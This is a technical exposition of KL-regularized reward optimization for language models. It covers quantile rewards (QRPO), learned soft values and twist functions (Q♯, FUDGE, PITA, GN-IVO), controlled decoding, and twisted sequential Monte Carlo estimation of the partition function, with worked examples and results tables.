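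QRPO beats REBEL by 3.7 to 10.3 points on chat. QRPO uses single responses instead of pairs and quantiles instead of raw rewards, and no experiment separates the effects of these two changes. A version of REBEL trained on quantile differences would show how much the known partition function contributes.

The number of reference rewards per prompt was 1 for Magpie-Air, 3 for UltraFeedback and 20 for LeetCode. More references helped steadily when the training responses came from the base model. They made little difference when the responses came from a stronger model, because those responses tend to beat nearly all the references.

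*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, describes a larger application with ten references per prompt. QRPO matched DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model and outperformed it for the 70-billion-parameter model. The Apertus version divides β by the length of each response, including in the formula for Z. The target probabilities then sum to one if a response's quantile is unrelated to its length, but not in general.

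### A different optimal policy

Quantile rewards change the optimal policy as well as the noise. In the bell-curve example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy for quantile rewards has a mean reward of about 1.5 instead of 10, because it gains almost nothing by moving from the top 1% of responses to the top 0.01%. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.3 instead of 50.

Matrenok and colleagues describe the new policy as roughly equivalent to sampling N = 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best, which means 11 responses at β = 0.1. The match is exact if the reward is log q instead of q, because the tilt then multiplies probabilities by q^(1/β), and the best of N samples has a quantile density proportional to q^(N−1).

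Applying a function f to the quantile changes the shape of the reward distribution, and the partition function becomes ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. If f is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the reward is normally distributed again, and Z = exp(1/(2β²)) exactly. But the noise then returns because the quantile is estimated. A response that beats all n references has an estimated quantile of 1, which this f turns into an infinite reward.

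Matrenok and colleagues reply that the choice of f matters less as β shrinks. They prove that all smooth, strictly increasing functions with a finite value and a non-zero slope at t = 1 lead to the same policy in the limit, if β is scaled in proportion to each function's slope at that point. When β is small, only quantiles near 1 matter, and every such function is close to a straight line there. For example, t² at 2β gives nearly the same policy as t at β. A direct expansion shows that the KL divergence between two such policies falls as β², faster than the rate they state, which is proportional to β. Their leading coefficient changes sign when the two functions are swapped, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

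The original reward is itself an increasing function of the quantile, F⁻¹(q), so this theorem applies to it if rewards have a maximum and their density there is neither zero nor infinite. The slope then depends on the prompt, so a single β for quantiles corresponds to a different β for each prompt on the original scale. Rewards that follow a bell curve have no maximum, so the theorem does not cover them. At the values of β used in practice, the choice of f can still matter. In preliminary experiments, log q performed slightly worse than q, and Matrenok and colleagues attribute this to training that stops short of the optimum.

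Quantiles also become less informative as the model improves. Once nearly all its responses beat nearly all the references, those responses all have quantiles close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the base model and sampling new references.

### Rewards with few possible values

The proof that quantiles are uniform fails when many responses share the same reward. With a pass/fail reward and success rate p, a success has quantile 1 and a failure 1 − p, so

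Z = p · exp(1/β) + (1 − p) · exp((1 − p)/β)

This again depends on an unknown p. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the frequency of each value from samples and using those estimates in the corresponding sum. They did not test this version and leave open how noisy it is. On LeetCode they avoided the problem by using the fraction of test cases passed, out of up to 100, as the reward and treating it as continuous.

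The quantile transformation also weakens a pass/fail reward, especially when successes are rare. It shrinks the gap between the rewards for success and failure from 1 to p, the success rate. With p = 5% and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the original reward succeeds 99.9% of the time, while the optimal policy for the quantile reward succeeds only 8% of the time.

### No values for partial texts

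Steering a model during generation requires comparing the soft values of partial texts, which neither approach gives. Taking differences or variances cancels the prompt's soft value, so it is never computed. QRPO gives a soft value, but it is the same for every prompt. Recomputing the quantiles among the continuations of each partial text would give every candidate token the same soft value, 1 + β log β, so the tokens could not be ranked. Keeping the prompt's quantiles preserves the ranking, but the continuations of a partial text are not uniformly distributed on that scale, so their average exponential is again unknown.

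A fully trained policy contains the missing information. The next-token formula shows that β log(π⋆(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) equals V(sa) − V(s), the change in soft value from adding token a. These differences become available only after training, when the policy can already generate the text without them.

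## Learning the soft value with a model

A separate model can predict soft values before any policy training. It reads a partial text s and outputs an estimate V_θ(s), where θ denotes the model's weights. Once trained, it can compare candidate next tokens without sampling continuations. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores only the 20 tokens that the base model ranks highest, using a single extra pass through a 1-billion-parameter model for all 20.

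Each response also provides many training examples, because its final reward labels every partial text along the way. Sixteen responses of 300 tokens to each of 7,500 questions give 36 million labelled partial texts, but only 120,000 separate rewards. In ablations by Zhou and colleagues, using all the later partial texts of a response instead of one raised accuracy by 1.8 points on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and by 2.9 points on MATH.

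Most partial texts occur only once in such data, and the log-mean-exp estimate from one continuation is just its reward. The network improves on this by pooling evidence from similar texts. But fitting V_θ(s) to the observed rewards with a squared error would give the mean reward, so a loss for soft values must average the exponentiated rewards, or something that determines their average.

### Squared error on the exponential

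The most direct loss compares a prediction ψ_θ(s) with the exponentiated reward of one base-model continuation:

(ψ_θ(s) − exp(r/β))²

The mean minimizes expected squared error, so with enough data ψ_θ(s) approaches E[exp(r/β) | s] = exp(V(s)/β). Zhao and colleagues call an approximation to this quantity a twist function and use it to resample partial texts.

When β is small, the largest targets account for nearly all of the loss. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 gives a target of 22,026 and a reward of 0.5 gives 148. A 10% error on the first target adds about 22,000 times as much loss as a 10% error on the second, although both errors change the soft value by about 0.01.

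With a pass/fail reward there are only two targets, and the loss equals (exp(1/β) − 1)² · (p_θ(s) − r)², where p_θ(s) is the predicted success probability. Dividing by the constant removes the huge numbers, but the loss still weights errors badly. Predicting 0 instead of 0.001 raises the expected loss as much as predicting 0.5 instead of 0.501, yet at β = 0.1 the first mistake lowers the soft value by 0.31 and the second by 0.0002.

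### Squared error on the soft Bellman recursion

Another loss asks for consistency between neighbouring partial texts:

(V_θ(s) − β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(V_θ(sa)/β))²

Training treats the second term as a fixed target, and at the end of a response the target is the reward. All targets are then on the scale of rewards. The training texts can come from any source, and training needs no new continuations, because the sum runs over the vocabulary using the base model's known probabilities.

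The drawback is that errors in each prediction carry over to the one before it. If the network overestimates every next token by 0.1, the target for s is also 0.1 too high. When the network is wrong about a single token, an overestimate can raise the target much more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Suppose all next tokens have the same true value, β is 0.1, and the network is wrong by 0.5 about a token that has a probability of 1%. An overestimate raises the target by 0.09, while an underestimate lowers it by only 0.001. Random errors therefore tend to push the learned values up, whereas a small sample of continuations gives an estimate that is too low on average. Rewards also enter only at the last token, so information about them has to travel back through the whole text. Zhou and colleagues avoid this kind of training because it is notoriously unstable with deep networks.

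### Classifying success

FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have a desired property. For a pass/fail reward the loss is the cross-entropy

−r log p_θ(s) − (1 − r) log(1 − p_θ(s))

Its minimum is at the true success probability p(s), which determines the soft value.

Cross-entropy suits this purpose better than squared error. Near the minimum, its excess loss is about (p_θ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so an error of a given size adds about 250 times as much loss at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.5. When successes account for most of Z, the error in the soft value is roughly β times the relative error in p, and cross-entropy comes closer than squared error to penalizing relative errors.

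Other rewards must be converted to labels between 0 and 1. If no reward exceeds 1, the label can be exp((r − 1)/β). But at β = 0.1, a reward of 0.5 gets a label of only 0.007, so the classifier has to distinguish very small probabilities from even smaller ones.

FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by the predicted success probability, which by Bayes' rule conditions the base model on success. Zhou and colleagues object that this does not solve the KL-regularized problem. For a pass/fail reward, however, the tilted distribution approaches the base model conditioned on success as β shrinks. At β = 0.1 the two are nearly the same wherever the success probability is well above 1 in 22,000.

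### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues propose a loss that compares whole distributions. At each position t, the twist function defines a distribution over partial texts, π_t, proportional to π_ref(s) · ψ_θ(s). The loss is the KL divergence from the true tilted distribution of partial texts to π_t, added up over positions. The direction of the divergence matters, since it heavily penalizes a twist function that gives almost no weight to a partial text with good continuations. To reduce the loss, training moves ψ_θ along

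E_π⋆[∇ log ψ_θ(s)] − E_π_t[∇ log ψ_θ(s)]

The first average raises the score of partial texts from the tilted distribution (the positive samples), and the second lowers the score of texts that the current twist function already scores highly.

The difficulty is obtaining positive samples. If successes are common, one can sample from the base model and keep the successes. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues approximate the first average with importance weights or with resampling guided by the current twist function. The method then needs good weights to learn the twist function, which is itself meant to improve the weights.

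With a 5% success rate, β = 0.1 and eight base-model samples per update, all eight samples fail about two-thirds of the time. The weights are then equal, so the samples treated as positives are an ordinary sample from the base model, and the update pulls the twist function back towards a constant. On average, successes get about 34% of the weight among the positives, compared with 99.9% under the true tilted distribution.

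SIXO, a related method from Lawson and colleagues (2022), trains a classifier to distinguish tilted samples from base-model samples. The classifier's log-odds approximate (V(s) − V(x))/β, where x is the prompt. SIXO depends on the same positive samples.

### Learning the distribution of rewards

Q♯ postpones the exponential until after training. Its network predicts the whole distribution of the rewards that the base model's continuations of s would earn. For a pass/fail reward this is one probability, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as FUDGE's. For other rewards, the network divides the range into bins and predicts a probability for each, with the loss −log(predicted probability of the bin containing r). The soft value is then

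V_θ(s) = β log Σ_i z_i · exp(b_i/β)

where z_i is the predicted probability of bin i and b_i is its reward. No loss term contains β, so training is equally stable at every β and one network serves them all.

The sensitivity to β reappears when computing the soft value. If a partial text can only earn 0 but the network gives the top bin a probability of 0.001, its soft value at β = 0.1 comes out as 0.31 instead of 0. A standard network cannot output a probability of exactly zero, so such errors are likely for texts that can only earn 0. Dropping the top bin for a text that reaches it 0.1% of the time underestimates the soft value by the same amount.

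Zhou and colleagues collect the data in rounds. In the first round, the base model generates the whole text. In later rounds, the guided model generates the beginning and the base model finishes it. The labels are still rewards of base-model continuations, as the definition of the soft value requires, but the partial texts are more like those the network will score in use. A second round added 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH in validation, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

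Their theorem limits the total shortfall of the guided models over K rounds. The leading term grows with the square root of the sum of χ² over the partial texts visited, and χ² also determines the error of the log-mean-exp estimate. For pass/fail rewards they replace χ² with its upper limit (1 − p)/p, and conclude that the bound need not depend on β if the base model has a sufficient chance of success. That condition has to hold for every partial text, including those that already contain a fatal mistake. For those texts p is close to zero, which makes the simplified bound very large, even though χ² itself is zero at p = 0. The bound also has the number of possible tokens as a factor, so it supports the method in principle but doesn't give a usable sample size.

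### What Controlled Decoding's average reward trades away

Mudgal and colleagues train a prefix scorer, a network that predicts the plain mean reward E[r | s]. One version, CD-FUDGE, fits the observed rewards with a squared error, which is a different loss from the original FUDGE's. Another, CD-Q, uses a Bellman recursion with an ordinary average over next tokens. With that average, overestimating the value of a token with 1% probability by 0.5 raises the target by 0.005, compared with 0.09 in the soft version.

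Both versions choose tokens with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · exp(E[r | sa]/β). This would be optimal if the base model wrote everything after the next token, but steering continues to the end. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two branches, where the left always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right gives 1 with probability 5% and otherwise 0. The mean rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so Controlled Decoding favors the left branch, choosing it with probability approaching 1 as β shrinks. At β = 0.1 the soft values are 0.1 and 0.70, and using them instead of the means multiplies the base model's odds of choosing the right branch by about 400.

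With a pass/fail reward the mean is the success probability, and the soft value increases with it, so the two scores always rank tokens in the same order. They differ in how strongly they push:

| Success probabilities after two tokens | Change in odds from the mean reward | Change in odds from the soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | × 403 | × 3.0 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | × 1.1 | × 9.6 |

These figures are for β = 0.1. Steering by the mean reward makes the model nearly deterministic where success is already likely and barely changes its behavior where success is rare. The difference disappears if a method uses only the ranking. One such variant, from Mudgal and colleagues, repeatedly samples K blocks of tokens and keeps the one with the highest score. It needed up to ten times fewer samples to reach the same reward as choosing the best of K whole responses.

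Controlled Decoding's objective is wrong but much easier to learn, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4 for any β. Missing a few successes at p = 0.001 changes the mean by 0.001 but can change the soft value by 0.3.

### Q♯ in experiments

Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to guide 8-billion-parameter ones, with β = 0.1 and 16 sampled responses per training question. The table gives percent accuracy with one answer per question, and the KL divergence from the base model.

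| Base model and test | Base | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH500 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH500 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The lead in accuracy is 0.6 to 2.2 points, but Controlled Decoding's divergence from the base model is two to three times as large. The odds in the table above may explain this. When Zhou and colleagues lowered β, Controlled Decoding's divergence grew quickly and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model.

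The same small network also raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH500 from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. Replacing the cross-entropy with a squared error lowered validation scores by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 points on MATH.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary pretraining teaches the shortcut of picking a first step at random and following it outward, which succeeds only once in d attempts on a graph with d arms. REINFORCE and a variant of DPO, which both adjust the model, did no better. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding both came close to 100%. Only the ranking of the first steps matters much in this puzzle, so it does not test whether soft values work better than mean rewards.

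### Learning from preferences

*Q♯* assumes a known reward. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, start from comparisons between pairs of responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a continuation y beats a reference continuation y₀ equal r(y) − r(y₀). They take as y₀ the continuation that the base model produces by always choosing its most likely token. The soft value is then

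V(s) = r(y₀) + β log E[exp(ℓ(y)/β) | s]

where ℓ(y) is the log-odds that y beats y₀. With one reference for all candidate next tokens, r(y₀) cancels from the comparison between them.

This formula is exact, but the practical algorithm does not use it. Its network learns the average probability that a continuation beats the reference, and the algorithm converts that average into log-odds. This step, which Bobbili and colleagues call certainty equivalence, replaces the soft value with a function of a mean, as Controlled Decoding does. Suppose every continuation after token A beats the reference with probability 0.6, while after token B half the continuations beat it with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. At β = 0.1, certainty equivalence favors A by a factor of 57, although the exact soft values favor B by a factor of 30 million.

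On GSM8K with Llama 3, PITA reached 77.1%, close to the 78.4% of Q♯, which had the true rewards. A version of Q♯ that first fitted a reward model to the preferences got 67.2%, below the unguided model's 69.1%. PITA's KL divergence was 6.15 and Q♯'s was 2.65. Bobbili and colleagues attribute the larger divergence to the source of the preference feedback, but the shortcut could also contribute, since raising average odds to the power 1/β exaggerates small differences. On the star graphs, PITA was right at least 99.7% of the time and Q♯ at least 97%.

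### Storing the values in the policy

A fully trained policy already contains the differences between soft values, and one method uses this to learn them without a second network. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, or GN-IVO, sample K responses to a prompt, cut them all off at the same position, and minimize

−Σ_i exp(r_i/β) · log[exp(V_θ(s_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(V_θ(s_j)/β)]

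Given the partial texts, the expected value of exp(r_i/β) is exp(V(s_i)/β). The loss is therefore a cross-entropy between the true and predicted shares of the group's total, and it determines the soft value up to a constant shared by all partial texts at that position. Choi and colleagues then use the policy as the value model by replacing exp(V_θ(s)/β) with π(s)/π_old(s), the ratio of the partial text's probabilities under the current and previous policies. The unknown constants cancel within the group.

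In practice, Choi and colleagues divide each weight exp(r_i/β) by the group's total for stability, and this breaks the theorem. With K = 2, β = 0.1, and partial texts whose success probabilities are 0.10 and 0.01, the exact exponentiated values have a ratio of about 10. But both responses fail 89% of the time, and each then gets a share of one half. The average shares are 0.545 and 0.455, a ratio of only 1.2. Larger groups reduce the distortion, which may partly explain why performance rose with K in their experiments.

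The results still favor scoring partial texts over scoring whole responses. In a test of helpful and harmless answers with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GN-IVO reached an average reward of 3.37, compared with 2.56 for its whole-response version and 2.01 for GRPO. Two methods with explicit value networks showed the opposite pattern. DRO, which assigns one value per prompt, scored 1.32, while OREO, which learns a soft value at every token, scored 0.88. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training an accurate value for each step. Each score is the best of three runs, so small gaps are unreliable. The maths results are less clear, because with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GN-IVO beat GRPO by only one question on AMC 2023 and one on AIME 2024.

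### A learned partition function

Some methods learn a value for the prompt alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, build on a loss that fits the policy and the partition function together:

(log Z_φ(x) + log(π(y)/π_old(y)) − r(y)/β)²

Apart from a factor of β², this is the squared error of A*-PO, but with a trainable log Z_φ replacing the frozen estimate and the previous policy serving as the reference. Z_φ is a small three-layer network that takes a stored representation of the prompt as input.

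If both parts fit perfectly, Z_φ is the true partition function. During training they do not. For a given policy π, the best-fitting value satisfies

β log Z_φ(x) = p_old(x) + β · KL(π_old‖π)

where p_old is the previous policy's average accuracy on the prompt. Kim and colleagues measured the last term and found its average to be below 0.004 throughout training, because each update changes the policy only slightly. So β log Z_φ is almost exactly the mean reward. At their setting of β = 0.05, a prompt with an accuracy of 0.5 has a soft value of 0.965, far from the 0.5 that the network learns.

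This does no harm in PACED-RL, which uses the predicted accuracy to choose prompts. The method trains on the questions whose predicted accuracy is closest to 0.5, and it reuses earlier correct answers to questions where the prediction was most wrong. Scoring the whole dataset of about 40,000 questions takes 0.11 seconds of a 370-second training step. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PACED-RL averaged 40.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for GRPO and 36.5% for FlowRL, an earlier method that learns Z_φ only to normalize the target. A method that finds medium-difficulty questions by having the model attempt them also reached 40.1%, but it generated four times as many responses.

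When Kim and colleagues replaced FlowRL's learned normalizer Z_φ with an average over the current batch of responses, training was faster and final accuracy was higher. The advantage of the learned network was that it could predict the normalizer before any responses were sampled.

### The missing tail

A network learns only from the sampled continuations it is trained on. If these include no rare successes, the training data provides no evidence of them, and the network's output does not reveal this. A predicted soft value of 0.05 looks the same whether it is based on thousands of relevant examples or none. With a set of sampled continuations, one can at least count the successes and compute a confidence limit.

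Pooling can help when all of a prompt's samples failed but similar texts elsewhere succeeded. A network trained on many integrals solved by a certain substitution can predict a high value for that substitution in a problem where all 16 samples failed. But pooling does not help if the continuations that determine the soft value are rare everywhere. In the bell-curve example with β = 0.1, suppose a million prompts share the same distribution of rewards and each gets 16 samples. The highest of the 16 million rewards would be about 5.4, while rewards near 10 determine the soft value. The pooled estimate would be roughly 3.8 instead of 5, and a network could do better only by extrapolating the shape of the curve.

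The network's cross-entropy on held-out data gives little warning of large errors in the soft value. Predicting a success probability of 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 raises the average cross-entropy by 0.014 and, at β = 0.1, lowers the soft value by 0.23. Predicting 0.58 when the truth is 0.50 raises the cross-entropy by almost as much, but at the same β it raises the soft value by only 0.015.

The selection of training data can add to the error. Zhou and colleagues drop every question on which all 16 responses are correct or all are wrong. This removes 44% of the questions with a 5% success rate and 85% of those with a 1% success rate. Because the remaining 1% questions each have at least one success, an average of 6.7% of their responses are correct, and the network learns to greatly overestimate their success rate. Part of this error cancels when the network is used to compare continuations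 of the same question. Losing the dropped questions is a clearer problem, because guidance could help most on them.

### Value networks against rollouts

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately a value network estimates the value of reasoning steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on MATH with PPO, whose value network predicts the current policy's mean reward. For each partial solution they tested, they sampled 256 continuations and treated the success rate as the true value. They also compared the network with their own method, which has no value network and instead averages the rewards of nine new continuations (rollouts) per step.

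The network's predictions came within 0.05 of the truth up to 65% of the time, and estimates from rollouts did so 70–90% of the time. An estimate from nine rollouts can't be that close when a step's true value is 0.5, because the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56. The rollouts' high score must come from the many steps after which success or failure is nearly certain.

The network did worse on a ranking test, in which Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and asked which had the highest true value. For most of training it was right about as often as random guessing (20%), and it improved only slightly later. Rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy throughout. Yet the network looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in rewards. A likely reason is that much of this variance lies between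 easy and hard problems, and a network can learn which problems are easy without learning which steps are good.

Replacing the network with rollouts also improved the trained model. Accuracy on MATH was 46.0% with rollouts and 42.8% with PPO. For the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath model, accuracy was 18.1% with PPO and 19.9%, 21.2% and 23.0% with one, three and nine rollouts per step.

These results concern ordinary values. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that PPO's network has to predict the rewards of a policy that changes with every update, while the soft value depends only on the base model and the reward. This difference may matter, because the target of Q♯ stays fixed and its network can train for several passes over the same data, as in ordinary supervised learning. Q♯'s gains in accuracy show that the network has learned something useful. Using the network's scores to pick the best of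 eight finished answers also raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on MATH500 from 43.9% to 54.0%.

Neither result shows that it can rank intermediate steps. Zhou and colleagues did not compare its predictions with large numbers of rollouts, and OREO's poor scores suggest that learning soft values step by step can fail too. A fixed target removes one cause of error, but later steps still vary more than early ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the network's errors grew as the solution progressed.

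Rollouts would also lose much of their advantage if the test used soft values at small β. For a step with a 5% chance of success, eight rollouts estimate the mean reward with a typical error of 0.08, but they estimate the soft value at β = 0.1 with a typical error of 0.57.

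## Resampling partial texts with twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) combines learned values with fresh samples. It extends many partial texts in parallel, uses a learned score to decide which to copy and which to drop, and corrects for those decisions with importance weights. A poor score therefore makes the estimate of Z noisier but does not bias it.

### Why early resampling saves samples

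Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the base model gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The base model then succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. A hundred complete samples contain no success 91% of the time, and the relative variance of the estimated success rate is 1,023/100, or about 10.

If a checker can recognize a wrong step as soon as the model writes it, we can drop the ruined texts after each step and replace them with copies of the sound ones, so that a hundred sound texts enter the next step. The fraction that survives each step estimates the probability of a correct step, one half, and the product of the ten fractions estimates the probability that all ten are correct, 1/1,024. The product's relative variance is (1 + 1/100)¹⁰ − 1, or 0.105, about a hundredth of the variance from complete samples. The model generates the same number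 of steps in both cases.

Most partial texts are neither certain to fail nor certain to succeed, so SMC needs a graded score. The natural choice is a learned twist function ψ(s), which approximates exp(V(s)/β).

### The algorithm

Zhao and colleagues start N particles from the same prompt, where they set ψ to 1. For every new token, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. For each particle s, sample a next token a from a proposal q(a | s), which can be the base model or something better.
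2. Compute the particle's incremental weight, w = [π_ref(a | s)/q(a | s)] · [ψ(sa)/ψ(s)]. At the last token, exp(r/β) takes the place of ψ(sa).
3. Record the average of the N weights.
4. Unless the texts are finished, draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and continue from those.

The estimate Ẑ is the product of all the recorded averages. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the last factor, but its main formula includes it. To produce a single output, the algorithm samples one of the finished texts with probability proportional to its last weight.

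Here is one round with four particles. The proposal is the base model, so each particle's weight is its new twist value divided by its old one.

| Particle | Old twist | New twist | Weight | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 3 | 60% | 2.4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.4 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.4 |

The average weight is 1.25. If the earlier averages multiply to 3.2, the running estimate rises to 4. Four draws might give A, A, C and A. B and D then disappear, and the three copies of A receive different next tokens. C has a high twist but a modest weight because its twist had already risen to 10 in earlier rounds. That rise gave it extra copies then, and dividing by the old twist avoids counting it again.

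### Why Ẑ is unbiased and its logarithm is not

Write G(s) for the exact value exp(V(s)/β) and let the base model be the proposal. A particle with one token left to generate has an expected last weight of G(s)/ψ(s). The preceding resampling picks particle i with probability wᵢ/Σw, so the expected average of the last weights is

Σᵢ (wᵢ/Σw) · G(sᵢ)/ψ(sᵢ)

Multiplying by the average weight recorded just before that resampling, Σw/N, cancels Σw. The ψ(sᵢ) in the numerator of each wᵢ cancels the ψ(sᵢ) below G(sᵢ). This leaves the average of G(sᵢ) divided by the twist one token earlier, with the exact value G(sᵢ) replacing the learned twist ψ(sᵢ). Repeating the argument back to the prompt leaves G at the prompt, which is Z.

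The argument holds for any positive twist function, however inaccurate. A twist of zero is safe only for a text that cannot contribute to Z, because a dropped text cannot be recovered.

As with complete samples, the logarithm of Ẑ is too low on average. When the relative variance of Ẑ is small, this bias is about half that variance. In the ten-step example with a hundred particles, the bias is about 0.05, whereas complete samples usually contain no success.

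### When all the weights are equal

The best proposal for a given twist function chooses each token with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · ψ(sa). Zhao and colleagues call it the twist-induced proposal and prove that it minimizes the variance of the next weight. Before the last token, the weight becomes

w = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · ψ(sa) / ψ(s)

which does not depend on the token that the particle happened to draw. If the twists are exact as well, the soft Bellman equation makes the numerator equal to the denominator. Every weight after the first is then 1, the first is Z, and a single particle gives the partition function without error.

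Even with exact twists, particle weights can still vary if the particles draw their tokens from the base model. In the example that introduced the soft Bellman equation, the base model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A particle that draws A from the base model has weight 0.34, and one that draws B has weight 6.9. With the twist-induced proposal, both weights are 1.

This proposal needs a twist for every token in the vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues build a network that outputs all of them in one pass. The exact weight of each possible last token depends on the reward, so computing them all would take one reward model call per token. They use a learned approximation for the last token too, and multiply the last weight by exp(r/β)/ψ for the token drawn.

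### An upper bound from one exact sample

Ordinary SMC gives a lower bound on log Z. To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the tilted distribution among the particles. Its tokens are fixed, and each resampling step keeps at least one copy. The other N − 1 particles draw their tokens as usual.

Let P be the distribution of everything that happens in an ordinary run, including the resampling choices, and P⁺ the distribution with a planted sample. For any particular run, the ratio of its probabilities under P⁺ and P is exactly Ẑ/Z. Taking the average logarithm of this ratio in both directions gives

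log Z − E_P[log Ẑ] = KL(P‖P⁺)

E_P⁺[log Ẑ] − log Z = KL(P⁺‖P)

Neither divergence can be negative, so log Ẑ is too low on average in ordinary runs and too high in planted ones.

The simplest case has no resampling. In the pass/fail example with a 5% success rate, β = 0.5 and eight samples, the estimate averages 0.110, below the true soft value of 0.139. Replacing one of the eight samples with a draw from the tilted distribution raises the average to 0.169. The gap between these lower and upper bounds also limits the KL divergence, in both directions, between the distribution of the selected output and the tilted distribution.

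Unlike the ordinary weights, this bound can expose missing successes, because a planted success makes the two bounds disagree. That success is difficult to obtain. Rejection sampling can produce one by drawing base-model continuations and accepting each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). If the method being tested fills the gap before a given ending, the base model can instead write a whole text. Its ending then serves as the given one, and the part before it is an exact sample.

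### The 2024 measurements

Zhao and colleagues tested these tools on models that were small by 2024 standards. In the first experiment, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with text that a classifier rated over 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find such a continuation, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists and the base model as proposal eventually closed the gap between the bounds, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal closed it with orders of magnitude fewer. Resampling then made no difference, because the proposal already used all the information in the twists.

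They also used the bounds to measure how close single samples from different methods come to each of three target distributions. One target favored toxic stories, and another favored one-star reviews from GPT-2 Medium. The third was over 15-token passages that precede a given 10-token ending, with results averaged over 2,000 endings. Each cell gives KL(q‖π⋆), the divergence of the method's distribution q from the target π⋆, followed by KL(π⋆‖q).

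| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twists, contrastive loss | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Twists, soft Bellman loss | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| Twists, SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| Twists, FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
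| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |

DPG (distributional policy gradient) fine-tunes a model to assign high probability to samples from the target, which minimizes the second divergence, while PPO minimizes the first. On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest first divergence, and the contrastive twists, which are trained with a loss similar to DPG's, have the lowest second divergence.

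Importance sampling needs about exp(KL(π⋆‖q)) samples, so the second number also shows roughly how many it would need. With the contrastive twists, that is about 3 samples for toxic stories and 7,000 for filling a gap. For the gap, DPG needs about 130 and FUDGE needs hundreds of millions. Filling the gap is hard even though the whole text is only 25 tokens long, because the ending is specific and the learned networks must handle any ending.

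### Where uneven weights come from

A twist function that overrates a flawed text can eliminate every sound text in one round of resampling. Suppose three of four particles are sound and have weight 1, while the fourth contains a mistake that the twist function scores as progress, giving it weight 20. Each draw picks the flawed text with probability 87%, and all four draws pick it 57% of the time. When the mistake later becomes obvious, the twist value drops for all four copies, and no sound text is left to replace them. The estimate of Z is then far too low. In runs where a sound text survives, the estimate is too high, which balances the low estimates.

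The base model is often a poor proposal because it rarely draws the tokens that receive large weights. In the two-token example, each particle has a 10% chance of drawing B, which gives it a weight of 6.9. With eight particles, there is a 43% chance that none draws B.

Small errors in the token weights multiply over a long text. If the logarithm of each token's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, then over 1,000 tokens without resampling, the logarithm of the total weight has a standard deviation of 3.2, and χ² is about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Resampling after every token prevents this accumulation and reduces the relative variance of Ẑ from about 22,000/N to about 10/N, so a hundred particles give a typical error of about 30%. This calculation assumes that errors at different tokens are independent. The assumption fails when a twist function scores the same argument wrongly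 for 200 tokens, and resampling then repeats the error.

At the last token, the actual reward replaces the twist function's prediction, so any uncertainty left in that prediction affects the final weights. At β = 0.1, a text with a predicted success probability of 50% has a twist of about 11,000. Its last weight is 2 if it succeeds and nearly zero if it fails. A text with a predicted probability of 1% that succeeds has a last weight of 100. If the other particles fail, it carries nearly all the weight, and there is no further round of resampling and extension to restore some variety.

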